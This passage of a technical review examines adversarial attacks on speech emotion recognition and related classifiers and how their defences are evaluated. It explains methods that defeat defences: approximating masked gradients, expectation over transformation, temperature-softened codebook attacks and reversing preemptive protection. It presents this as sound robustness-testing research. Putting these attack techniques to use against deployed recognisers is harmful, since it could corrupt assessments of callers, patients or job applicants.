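Gradients can also become useless without any rounding. PixelDefend cleans an image by running a generative network over it many times, and a gradient that passes through this long computation can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy and dismissed attacks that compute gradients through the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient and reduced accuracy to 9%.

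Athalye and colleagues found no sign of hidden gradients in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with PGD, and could not push its accuracy below the level originally reported. Unlike rounding, adversarial training changes the network's parameters, so it can move the decision boundary.

### Vocoders and codecs in other speech tasks

Speech defences can hide gradients too. Joshi and colleagues put a vocoder in front of their speaker identifier. The vocoder reduces a recording to a log-Mel spectrogram and generates a new waveform from it. They tested two attackers who accounted for the vocoder. One approximated its gradient with that of the identity function, and the other computed it exactly.

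Under BIM with ε = 0.01, accuracy was 99.5% against an attacker who replaced the vocoder with the identity function when computing gradients, and 0.8% against one who used exact gradients. The identity function was probably a poor substitute because a vocoder's output can sound like the original but differ from it sample by sample. At ε = 0.001, the vocoder still helped somewhat against exact gradients, with 36.4% accuracy compared with 2.3% for the undefended network.

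Neural audio codecs are a newer version of the same idea. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three of them as defences for transcription. A codec's encoder turns short slices of sound into lists of numbers. The codec replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, subtracts that entry, and uses a second codebook to approximate what is left:

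rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − Qₖ(rₖ)

Here, rₖ is the residual that codebook k encodes, and Qₖ picks the entry in that codebook nearest to rₖ. A decoder turns the sum of the chosen entries back into sound. More codebooks preserve more detail, including more of a perturbation. Picking the nearest entry is a form of rounding, so its gradient is also zero almost everywhere.

Prescott and colleagues first used a PGD attack computed on the transcriber alone. With ε = 0.001, the attack raised the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper from about 5% to 38%. The neural codecs brought the error rate back down to between 9% and 11%, while MP3 and Opus compression left it at 19% to 20%. An intermediate number of codebooks often worked best, because too few garbled the speech and too many let the perturbation through.

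Prescott and colleagues then tried an attacker who approximated the codec with the identity function and averaged over slightly jittered copies of the recording. Even with ε = 0.005, this attacker caused a word error rate of only about 7% with the same codec settings. This result is suspicious because an attacker who knew about the codec and had five times the budget did less damage than one who ignored it. They found that the attack had barely increased the loss it was meant to maximise, so the search was failing.

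Their stronger attack replaces the choice of one codebook entry with a weighted average of all of them. An entry at distance d from the current list gets a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / τ)

This average changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient. The attack gradually lowers τ from about 1.0 to 0.1, which moves the average towards the single nearest entry. The final test uses the ordinary codec. Word error rates rose substantially for codecs with a small or moderate number of codebooks, and the advantage of the intermediate settings largely disappeared.

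The first version of *Trade-offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) reported that the gains persisted under adaptive attacks, but the revision shows that this conclusion depended on a weak adaptive attack. Even the stronger attack used no restarts and one fixed schedule for τ, so a more careful attacker might do more damage.

### Averaging over random choices

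Suppose the toy recogniser instead discards a randomly chosen half of the samples and doubles the rest. The attacker cannot predict which half will be kept, but does not need to, because the old perturbation pushes every sample in the harmful direction. Any 24,000 kept samples lower the score by 24,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.48.

In a real network, a gradient computed for one random choice may not suit the next. The attacker can draw several choices t₁ to tₙ at each step and average their gradients:

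(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(tᵢ(x), y)

This method, called expectation over transformation, favours changes that work across most of the random choices and cancels those that depend on a particular choice.

Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation against an image defence that randomly resizes each picture and pads its edges. Its inventors had called an attack over many of the random patterns "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Chang and colleagues put much the same procedure in front of their federated emotion recogniser.

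Randomness can still help if the network is trained to cope with it, as in randomised smoothing, where the system adds random noise to a recording before classifying it. Joshi and colleagues found that this defence kept speaker identification accuracy at 97.7% under BIM with ε = 0.01, where the undefended network scored zero. Accuracy on clean recordings was 98%. With ε = 0.1, accuracy under attack fell to 18.9%.

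However, the 97.7% figure may be too high, because the main BIM tests apparently took only seven steps and Joshi and colleagues do not report averaging gradients over the noise. When they ran BIM and PGD for 50 or 100 steps against smoothing combined with the vocoder, accuracy fell from about 95% in the shorter tests to between 70% and 78%. Even these longer attacks used only approximate gradients for the vocoder.

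Emotion recognition probably could not tolerate this much noise either. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives an SNR of −6 dB for speech with an average amplitude of 0.1, so the noise is louder than the voice. Everyday noise at an SNR of 20 dB lowered the UAR of Latif, Rana and colleagues' emotion recogniser by 27 points, although they had not trained it on noisy speech. The loss of accuracy also varies between speaker tasks. When Joshi and colleagues checked whether two recordings came from the same person, smoothing with half as much noise, followed by the vocoder, raised the error rate on speech that had not been attacked from 2.2% to 21.3%.

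### Noise that a network learns to add

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tried to make the added noise less harmful to ordinary speech. Their purifier, PnP, blends random noise with a noise pattern that a network predicts for each recording. They train it so that both clean and attacked recordings still resemble the original speaker after purification. PnP-Gaussian adds the blended noise to the recording, while PnP-Diff mixes the noise and the recording in proportions taken from diffusion models, generative networks that learn to remove noise step by step.

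The table gives equal error rates for speaker verification, measured at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. Both attacks took 50 gradient steps with momentum. The fixed attack used only the verifier's gradients, while the adaptive attack also computed gradients through the defence.

| Defence | No attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
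| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Plain random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure (noise, then a denoising network) | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

All five defences look good against the fixed attack, with error rates between 3.8% and 6.7%, but they differ against the adaptive attack. PnP-Gaussian loses most of its protection, while the error rate with two-step PnP-Diff roughly doubles but stays far below the undefended 69.35%.

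The adaptive attack did four times as much damage to the system with plain noise as to the one with AudioPure. This is puzzling because plain noise distorts recordings about as much as AudioPure does, and Bai and colleagues show that nearly all of AudioPure's benefit comes from its noise. The attack may have failed to get useful gradients through AudioPure's denoising network, in which case the 10.4% figure overstates AudioPure's robustness.

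Alternatively, the attacker may have computed the perturbation for the exact noise used in the test, in which case 41.6% would overstate the defence's weakness. That would explain why the error rate on the same attacked recordings was only 2.4% once Bai and colleagues removed the noise. They do not report averaging over random noise in the adaptive attack, so a stronger attack might raise the 9.35% for PnP-Diff.

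### What a sound adaptive test requires

A reliable test starts with a precise claim about what the attacker knows, how the perturbation's size is measured, how large it can be and how much accuracy remains under attack. The defence should be final before anyone designs the attack, because a developer who patches each weakness as it appears has tested only the previous version. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to a final check on test data.

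An attack on a speech emotion recogniser should cover the whole system. This means computing or approximating gradients through any purifier, the spectrogram calculation and the classifier, and averaging them over any random choices. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend keeping the attack simple and checking that increasing its loss brings it closer to success. In one defence they studied, the loss used by its inventors could rise without changing the label.

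The search must then run long enough. For one group of image classifiers that vote on each label, its developers reported 48% robust accuracy after ten attack steps. Using only existing techniques, Tramèr and colleagues cut this to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack from other starting points brought it to 7%, and doing the same with a different type of attack brought it to zero.

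Several signs suggest that an attack is failing for technical reasons and that the defence may be weaker than it looks. Athalye and colleagues list the following:

- An attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with full access.
- A random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
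- Some inputs survive even when the budget has no limit.

An attacker who can change a recording without limit could replace it entirely, so any failure points to a fault in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues used this sign when testing a speech defence that transcribes the opening of a recording separately and raises an alarm if the result doesn't match the start of the full transcript. The adaptive attack designed by the defence's inventors sometimes failed even without a limit. Tramèr and colleagues built one that jointly optimised the transcripts of the full recording and of its first quarter, half and three quarters. It produced the chosen sentence and avoided the alarm every time, even when the defence picked the length of the opening at random. The median peak size of the perturbation rose only from 41 to 46 units on a 16-bit scale of 65,536.

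A tester who runs several attacks should count the system as fooled on a recording if any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a system on 30 of 100 recordings and another fools it on a different 30. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves only 40%.

Automated attack software doesn't remove the need for this work. Tramèr and colleagues compared their own attacks with AutoAttack, a standard package, on four of the same defences. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while their attacks broke the defence completely.

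### Do real attackers know the defence?

A call-centre employee who wants a better mood score has probably never read the developer's code, so it might seem unfair to test a defence against an attacker who has the purifier's parameters. Athalye and colleagues accept that a developer may keep some things secret, but they would at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and submit inputs to the system. They would not limit the attacker's computing time, since making an attack ten times slower does not make the classifier more accurate under attack.

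An attack can get past a defence the attacker doesn't know about, so the call-centre employee could succeed with even less knowledge than this minimum. In the rounding example, someone who knew nothing about the rounding computed the perturbation that worked. An attacker who searches using only the system's labels automatically accounts for the defence, because the system applies it before returning each label. The employee also doesn't need to understand the attack if someone else has turned it into a program.

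Keeping a defence secret can still help a lot for a time, as the gap between the two attackers' results against the vocoder shows. But Joshi and colleagues built that vocoder with public code and public recordings, so an attacker could train a similar one and use its gradients instead. They did not test that attacker, who seems more realistic than either of the two they tested.

Tramèr and colleagues would move results for attackers unaware of the defence to an appendix, because such attackers are easy to stop. That makes sense for a paper that claims general robustness. A company choosing a purifier for its call centre has reason to look at the figures for both unaware and adaptive attackers, because many of its attackers may be careless. But it should not expect the higher figure, for unaware attackers, to last once details of the purifier leak.

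## How much robustness is left when the attack is built for the defence?

Mousavi and colleagues tested a defence against an attacker who computes gradients through the whole defended system, a test that most SER defences have lacked. The attacker could add a perturbation at an SNR of 30 dB. Without the defence, three widely used speech models recognised the emotion in 67% to 71% of ordinary IEMOCAP recordings and in about 1% of attacked ones. With it, they recognised the emotion in 30% to 34% of attacked recordings. This is a large gain, but a recogniser that always answers "neutral" would score about the same.

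### When does an attack change the answer?

The recognisers use the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. The pre-trained network, called the backbone, stays fixed while the developer trains two small parts on labelled speech. The first is a set of weights αₗ, which add up to one and mix the backbone's layers:

z(x) = Σₗ αₗ · qₗ(x)

Here, qₗ(x) is the output of layer l, averaged over the recording and rescaled. The second part is a linear classifier, which gives each emotion k the score wₖ · z(x) + bₖ and predicts the emotion with the highest score.

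Suppose the correct emotion is i. The classifier prefers it to a rival j as long as z(x) lies on the right side of the flat boundary where their scores are equal. The distance to that boundary is the margin:

mⱼ(x) = [(wᵢ − wⱼ) · z(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ] / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

A perturbation δ moves the representation by r = z(x + δ) − z(x). Only the part of r that points straight at the boundary reduces the margin, and that part can't be longer than r itself. The label therefore holds whenever

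‖r‖ < m(x), where m(x) is the smallest of the margins mⱼ(x)

We can apply the condition to the toy recogniser by treating the waveform as its representation. The angry clip scores 0.3 and the weights have a length of 0.01 × √48,000, or 2.19, so the clip lies 0.3 / 2.19 = 0.137 from the boundary. Moving every sample by 0.0005 gives a perturbation of length 0.110, which is too short to change the label in any direction. Moving every sample by 0.001 gives a length of 0.219, which is enough to change the label in some directions. Random noise of the same length barely changes the score, so a perturbation that breaks the condition may still leave the label unchanged.

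A developer can therefore make the representation move less, or place the boundaries further away. Mousavi and colleagues do both, in two stages.

### Stage 1: steadying every layer

In the first stage, before any task was chosen, Mousavi and colleagues retrained each backbone on 100 hours of unlabelled speech. They used a form of adversarial training that targets changes in the layers' outputs instead of wrong labels. For each batch, a ten-step PGD attack searched for the perturbation that changed those outputs most, and training then reduced that change.

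Let dₗ be the average squared change in layer l's output, relative to that layer's usual level. The attack and the training both use a smooth version of the maximum over all L layers:

(1/β) · log[(1/L) · Σₗ exp(β · dₗ)]

When β is close to zero, this is the plain average. Mousavi and colleagues set β to 30, which gives most of the weight to the least stable layers. A later task may use any mixture of layers, but a mixture cannot move further than its least stable layer, so keeping the least stable layer steady limits the movement for every task.

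Stabilising only the last layer gives no such limit. On emotion recognition with wav2vec 2.0, robust accuracy was 9.8% when training stabilised only the last layer and 26.5% when it stabilised all the layers.

The training also needs a penalty for drifting from the original backbone's outputs on clean speech. Without one, a network can reduce movement by making all its outputs small, which also erases the differences between emotions. When Mousavi and colleagues removed the penalty, movement fell by 93% instead of 82%, averaged over four tasks. But clean accuracy dropped by 21 points instead of 2, and most of the gain in robust accuracy disappeared.

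### Stage 2: widening the margins

Next, the developer trains the mixing weights and the classifier on clean, labelled recordings in the usual way. This training does not directly control the margins, because doubling every weight and constant in the classifier doubles the gaps between scores and lowers the loss on correctly classified recordings without moving any boundary.

The second stage keeps the backbone and the mixing weights fixed and retrains the classifier to increase the margin itself. Because the margin formula divides by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, doubling the weights no longer helps. In place of the single smallest margin, the training uses

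−τ · log Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ(x) / τ), with τ = 0.1

This quantity never exceeds the smallest margin, and it also depends on other nearby competing classes. On wav2vec 2.0, it added 4.2 points of robust accuracy across the four tasks, compared with 1.7 points for the plain minimum. The stage uses no attacked speech.

### The emotion results

In the table, accuracy on clean speech is before the slash and robust accuracy is after it. Both are averages over three training runs of the small task-specific parts.

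| Defence | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% / 0.8% | 68.9% / 0.9% | 71.2% / 1.3% |
| Last layer only | 64.8% / 9.8% | 66.3% / 11.4% | 68.5% / 12.9% |
| Stage 1 | 65.2% / 26.5% | 66.8% / 29.1% | 68.9% / 31.5% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 64.0% / 29.6% | 65.5% / 32.7% | 67.7% / 34.0% |
| Stage 1, then classifier trained on attacked speech | 62.1% / 31.8% | 63.6% / 34.9% | 65.8% / 36.9% |
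| Full adversarial training | 62.6% / 38.7% | – | – |

Stage 1 provides most of the robustness. Stage 2 adds 2.5 to 3.6 points under attack but loses slightly over one point on clean speech.

The undefended model fails almost completely even at 30 dB, where the noise is far weaker than in the STAA-Net experiments. In those experiments, loud noise could have explained much of PGD's success against wav2vec 2.0.

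Full adversarial training, which also updates the backbone for emotion recognition, does clearly better than the two-stage method. It keeps 9 more points under attack and loses 1.4 more on clean speech, but it needs more computing time for each new task. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, full adversarial training takes 10.7 hours per task, while the two-stage method takes 18.9 hours per backbone for stage 1 and 0.37 hours per task for stage 2. The two-stage method is slower for emotion recognition alone, at 19.3 hours, but takes less total time once there are two or more tasks. For four tasks, it needs 20.4 hours instead of 42.8.

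### Four attacks instead of one

Mousavi and colleagues attacked every recording in four ways. The first attack, AutoPGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and it maximised the ordinary classification loss. The second reduced the margin, the third moved the representation z as far as possible, and the fourth shaped the perturbation so that the speech masked it. Each attack ran for 50 steps from two starting points and computed gradients through the backbone, the layer mixture and the classifier.

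The table shows what the two-stage defence on wav2vec 2.0 kept under each attack.

| Attack | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 69.5% | 73.1% | 40.5% | 34.7% |
| Smallest margin | 68.4% | 68.3% | 42.2% | 32.1% |
| Largest movement | 76.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 44.3% |
| Masked by the speech | 79.5% | 86.3% | 53.0% | 45.8% |
| Correct under all four | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% |

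The emotion recogniser appears to have 45.8% accuracy when tested with only the masked attack, but the margin attack lowers this to 32.1%. A further 2.5% of recordings withstand the margin attack but are misclassified under one of the other attacks. AutoPGD does more damage than the margin attack in speaker identification but less in the other tasks, so no single attack is strongest for every task.

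The attack that maximises movement of the representation is fairly weak, even though it targets the quantity that stage 1 reduces. This is probably because it can move the representation a long way without moving it towards a decision boundary.

The masked attack also had to meet the 30 dB limit, so its 45.8% doesn't measure the system's performance against inaudible noise in general. An attacker limited only by audibility could use more energy and might do more damage.

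Mousavi and colleagues found that more steps and restarts did not further lower robust accuracy on wav2vec 2.0. This makes it less likely that the search stopped too early, though a different attack could still find more failures. They also varied the perturbation budget from 24 to 36 dB, but report those results only for intent classification. All the attacks are untargeted, so the results don't measure how often a call-centre employee could obtain a chosen label, such as "happy".

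### Is 30% any better than always saying "neutral"?

If a recogniser always outputs the same label, no perturbation can change its output. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy, which is the share of the test set with that label. On IEMOCAP, that share depends on which recordings the researchers keep.

Mousavi and colleagues cite the protocol in *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for pre-trained speech models. The protocol keeps neutral, happy, sad and angry recordings "with a similar amount of data points". That fits the usual selection, which merges "excited" with "happy", according to *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023). The usual selection contains 5,531 clips, 1,708 of them neutral. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025)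 gives the same share of neutral clips, 30.88%.

Always answering "neutral" would therefore score 30.9%. The defended wav2vec 2.0 system scores slightly lower, at 29.6%, and the defended HuBERT and WavLM systems score slightly higher, at 32.7% and 34.0%.

Other versions of the test would make the comparison less favourable. Antoniou and colleagues point out that IEMOCAP has no official test set. Yang and colleagues describe testing on each of its five recording sessions in turn, but the Hugging Face page *Hubert-Base for Emotion Recognition*, which offers a downloadable version of one of their models, lists an accuracy of 64.92% on session 1 alone. Yang and colleagues published the same figure for the model, so their scores may come from one session.

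Their results also hint at the share of neutral clips in session 1. When they gave their linear classifiers plain frequency-band energies instead of a pre-trained model's outputs, the classifiers failed on every task. They recognised 8.6% of keywords, about what guessing among twelve classes gives, but 35.4% of emotions. A classifier that has learned nothing useful tends to predict the most common label, so 35.4% may be the neutral share. If Mousavi and colleagues tested on the same session, all three defended systems did worse than always answering "neutral".

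The neutral share is higher still without the excited clips. *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2019) apparently leaves them out, and 38.0% of its selection is neutral. Only full adversarial training scores higher than that, at 38.7%, and its score varied by about 2.5 points between runs.

Always answering "neutral" is useless for recognising emotion because it would never flag a depressed patient or an angry caller, and its UAR is 25%. The defended system could have a better UAR under attack if its remaining correct answers were spread over all four emotions. Mousavi and colleagues do not break the results down by emotion, so we can't tell whether most of those answers are "neutral".

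The defended wav2vec 2.0 system still gets 64% of ordinary recordings right, and most recordings may never be attacked. The defence lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on ordinary speech and raises it by 28.8 on attacked speech, so it gives more correct answers overall once attackers alter more than about 11% of the recordings. Below that level, the defence makes sense only if a mistake caused by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary one. A hiring firm might reasonably think so, because applicants who cheat would gain at the expense of those who don't.

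### Why does emotion do worse than keywords?

The same backbones and defence give much better results when the task is to recognise a keyword or the intent of a spoken command.

| Task | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | WavLM | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 92.3% / 67.4% | 91.2% / 69.4% | 93.1% / 71.6% | 73–77% |
| Intent | 91.6% / 66.7% | 94.5% / 72.5% | 94.4% / 71.1% | 73–77% |
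| Speaker | 83.6% / 37.7% | 86.8% / 41.5% | 90.9% / 44.4% | 45–49% |
| Emotion | 64.0% / 29.6% | 65.5% / 32.7% | 67.7% / 34.0% | 46–50% |

Part of the 38-point gap between the two tasks exists before any attack, because the wav2vec 2.0 emotion recogniser has lower clean accuracy than the keyword recogniser. If it kept the same share of its clean accuracy under attack as the keyword recogniser does, it would score about 47%, so lower clean accuracy accounts for about 21 of the 38 points. The other 17 arise because the attack overturns a larger share of its correct labels. Mousavi and colleagues do not test why, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

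Disputed labels may be one cause, since annotators have much less room to disagree about keywords than about emotions. Only 7,532 of IEMOCAP's 10,039 clips have a label that most annotators chose, according to *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022). Researchers usually discard the rest, but a clip that two annotators called sad and one called neutral can stay in. A good recogniser might place such a clip close to the boundary between the two emotions, where a small shift is enough to change the predicted label.

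This explanation seems incomplete, because speaker identification loses about the same proportion of its accuracy as emotion recognition does, even though nobody disputes who is speaking. Perturbations may disturb the cues to how a voice sounds more easily than the cues to which words are spoken. But speaker identification also has far more possible answers than the other tasks, so its margins may be small for that reason instead.

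The small amount of emotional speech could also matter. Antoniou and colleagues count about seven hours from ten speakers in the four-emotion selection, so the classifier has few voices from which to learn the boundaries between emotions.

Mousavi and colleagues report margins and movement only as averages over the four tasks. Figures for each task would show whether emotion recognition has smaller margins or larger movement. Repeating the attack on clips whose annotators all agreed would test the idea about disputed labels.

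### Can anyone guarantee a correct answer?

Robust accuracy is the share of recordings a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried so far, so a better attack could always lower it. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the model's answer for a particular recording.

To use the movement and margin condition as a certificate, a developer would need to know the largest movement that any permitted perturbation could cause. An attack finds only the largest movement among the perturbations it tries. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) encounters this problem in a system that identifies which language someone is speaking. If the network can never move its representation by more than L times the length of the perturbation, a margin of m guarantees the label against every perturbation shorter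 than m/L. For large networks like wav2vec 2.0, the provable bound L can be so loose that the guarantee covers almost no perturbations. The paper therefore treats its certificates on the representation as the main result, and those on the audio as conservative diagnostics.

#### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It classifies many copies of the recording, each with different random noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label. A small perturbation shifts all the copies slightly, which can change only some of the votes. As Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, set out, the label cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

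R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here, p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The value of Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 0.977 and 3.2 when p is 0.9993. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a sample of noisy copies.

With σ = 0.02 and 10,000 votes per clip, Park and colleagues' keyword recogniser classified 92% of clips correctly with some guarantee of robustness. The typical guarantee held only for perturbations at an SNR of 66 dB or higher. An attacker allowed to go down to 30 dB can use about 63 times the largest amplitude that guarantee covers.

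Louder noise would extend the guarantee, but emotion recognition would need a great deal of it. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, R is only about 3.2σ. A 4.5-second clip, the average length in IEMOCAP, has 72,000 samples at 16,000 per second. If its average amplitude is 1, a perturbation at 30 dB has a length of 0.0316 × √72,000, or 8.5, so σ would have to be about 2.7. The noise would then carry roughly seven times as much energy as the voice. More votes would reduce the required noise only slowly. An emotion recogniser would have to learn to work in such noise, although much fainter everyday noise can already cause many errors.

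Adding the noise to the log-Mel spectrogram instead gives a guarantee that covers changes to the spectrogram. Park and colleagues warn that it does not directly cover changes to the waveform, which is what an attacker submits.

Certified robustness for spoken dialogue systems also falls short of the attacks tested. The certificate in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) covers perturbations only up to about −26 dB, while the attacks in the paper's experiments range from −20 to 0 dB. The paper calls the certificate a "guaranteed floor" and relies on ordinary attack tests for larger perturbations.

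#### A certificate for emotion

No published certificate seems to cover emotion recognition from the voice alone. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest, certifying a recogniser on RAVDESS that uses both voice and face. It assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of pieces of the input, but can change each by any amount.

The method classifies 100 random subsets of the input, each with 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio samples, and takes a vote. If an attacker changes 8 frames and 8 samples, about 61% of all possible subsets contain none of the changes, so the recogniser's answers on those stay the same. In the worst case, the other 39% all switch from the winning label to the runner-up, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 78 percentage points. Wang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for more than 40% of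 the test recordings.

With 10 changed frames and 10 changed samples, the figure drops to zero, apparently because there are too few votes. The winning label would need a lead of about 93 percentage points, but even 100 unanimous votes give a cautious estimate of only about 92% for its share. More votes should therefore make it possible to certify some recordings against this many changes, but would require more computation.

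A guarantee against changes to ten audio samples would cover only a few isolated clicks. It would not apply to the 30 dB attacks of Mousavi and colleagues, which can change every sample slightly.

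## Can speech be protected before an attacker gets it?

In a preemptive defence, a trusted party alters a recording before an attacker gets it, so that a later attack is less likely to change its label. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on speech emotion recognition (SER). The evidence comes from image classifiers and from research on hiding a speaker's identity, so it applies to SER only indirectly.

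### Moving a recording away from the boundary

The defender looks for a protective change p to the recording x that solves

min over p in P of max over δ in Δ of J(x + p + δ, y)

P is the set of changes the defender is willing to make. The attacker's inner problem, with budget Δ, is the same as in adversarial training. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts a single recording instead of the network's parameters.

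In the toy recogniser, the angry clip scores 0.3, and moving every sample by 0.001 in the worst direction lowers the score by 0.48. A defender who gets the clip first can move every sample by the same amount in the opposite direction, which raises the score to 0.78. An attack of the same size then only brings it back to 0.3, so the label stays "angry".

In *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the defender tries to move an image into a robust region while keeping its correct label. The robust region is the set of images whose label no permitted perturbation can change. For the toy recogniser and a budget of 0.001, the region contains every clip that scores above 0.48 or below −0.48. The angry clip starts outside the region, and the protective change moves it inside.

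But the defender has to know that the clip is angry. If the defender guesses "calm", the protective change lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.18, and the label is wrong before anyone attacks.

An attacker may also be able to remove the protection. Subtracting the protective change returns the score to 0.3, and an ordinary attack then lowers it to −0.18. The attacker has moved each sample by 0.002 in total, but the final clip differs from the original by only 0.001 per sample, so it is no noisier than an unprotected clip after an ordinary attack.

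### Protecting images with a surrogate network

*Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Minimal Sufficient Preemptive Defence (MSPD), which earlier versions of the paper called Fast Preemption. MSPD is meant to protect a picture before someone posts it, when they don't know which network will later classify it.

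The defender uses an accurate classifier to guess the label and a surrogate network to provide the gradients. The surrogate has to be adversarially trained, because adversarially trained networks have similar gradients. The similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of an unseen target was 0.49, where 1 means identical directions. For two ordinary networks used as surrogates, it was about 0.01 or less.

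MSPD then makes two passes. The forward pass takes a step that lowers the loss for the guessed label:

x − α · g

The backward pass takes a step that raises the loss, as an attacker would, and then reflects the result to the other side of the starting image:

2x − (x + α · g)

In both passes, g is the gradient averaged over 20 copies of the image with slight random noise, and a projection keeps the change within the defender's budget.

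Wang and colleagues argue that forward steps lower the loss quickly but fit the surrogate too closely, while backward steps transfer better to other networks. But with one step per pass, the two formulas give the same result from the same starting image, since 2x − (x + αg) = x − αg. The method therefore seems close to taking two ordinary steps down a smoothed gradient. This fits the experiments, in which either pass alone gave a robust accuracy of 86.5% and the two together gave 88.1%.

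The table shows results under PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The defender and the attacker could each change any pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy on unattacked images comes before the slash and robust accuracy after it.

| Target network | Adversarially trained? | Unprotected images | Images protected by MSPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | Yes | 93.9% / 77.1% | 95.9% / 88.1% |
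| XCiT-L12 | Yes | 92.8% / 60.2% | 95.3% / 78.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | No | 94.8% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 0.4% |
| ResNet-56 | No | 94.3% / 2.5% | 95.3% / 4.0% |

Across ten adversarially trained networks, MSPD raised average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.0% to 78.3%, while the best earlier preemptive method reached 73.1%. MSPD took 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 34 seconds for the earlier method.

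MSPD hardly helped networks without adversarial training, even when the surrogate was the target itself. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker has so many ways to mislead such a network that one protective pattern can block only a few of them. This is discouraging for SER, because Mousavi and colleagues' undefended recognisers, with about 1% accuracy under attack, resemble these image networks. If the image results carry over to speech, a company would need to train its recogniser adversarially before preemptive protection could add much.

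Another obstacle is that the defender has to guess each recording's label. MSPD raised average accuracy on unattacked images from 90.3% to 94.2%, probably because it pushes each image towards the label chosen by a good classifier. Emotion recognisers are less reliable. A defender using one with 70% accuracy, which is typical of those undefended recognisers, would push three recordings in ten towards the wrong emotion and make those errors harder to change.

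### Can an attacker reverse the protection?

In most of these tests, the attacker did not know about the protection. Wang and colleagues therefore designed an attack called Preemptive Reversion, which first applies the same defence to the protected image again. The second protective change should resemble the first, so subtracting it approximately recovers the original:

x̃ = x_p − (D(x_p) − x_p) = 2x_p − D(x_p)

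Here, x_p is the protected image and D is the defence. This works perfectly in the toy recogniser because protecting the clip again moves every sample by another 0.001 in the same direction, so the attacker knows exactly what to subtract.

On WideResNet-94-16, protection raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.0% to 86.3%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 76.2%. The paper emphasises the remaining gain of 2.2 points, but reversal removed about 10 of the 12 points the defence had added. Reversal also lowered accuracy with an earlier preemptive defence from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the unprotected level.

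This reversal requires the exact surrogate, including its parameters, and the defender's settings. An attacker who knew only the surrogate's design and training data had to train a substitute and could undo little of the protection. JPEG compression and a diffusion-based purifier distorted the images without removing the protection.

Wang and colleagues call full access unrealistic and compare the surrogate to a secret key. Their experiments used public surrogates, but they recommend training a private one for better security. They argue that even a public surrogate would be hard to identify because the attacker would also have to match its settings. But an attacker who can see the target's output doesn't need to be certain which surrogate was used. They can try the reversal with each likely surrogate, attack every result and keep one that changes the label.

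The results of these tests can also depend on where the attacker's budget is measured from. Wang and colleagues measure it from the protected image and argue that this makes the test harder for the defender, because the attacked image can end up twice the budget away from the original. In the toy example, the same rule helps the defender. An attacker who must stay within 0.001 of the protected clip can only cancel the protection, but one who must stay within 0.001 of the original could reach a clip that would be labelled "calm".

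### Existing protection for speech

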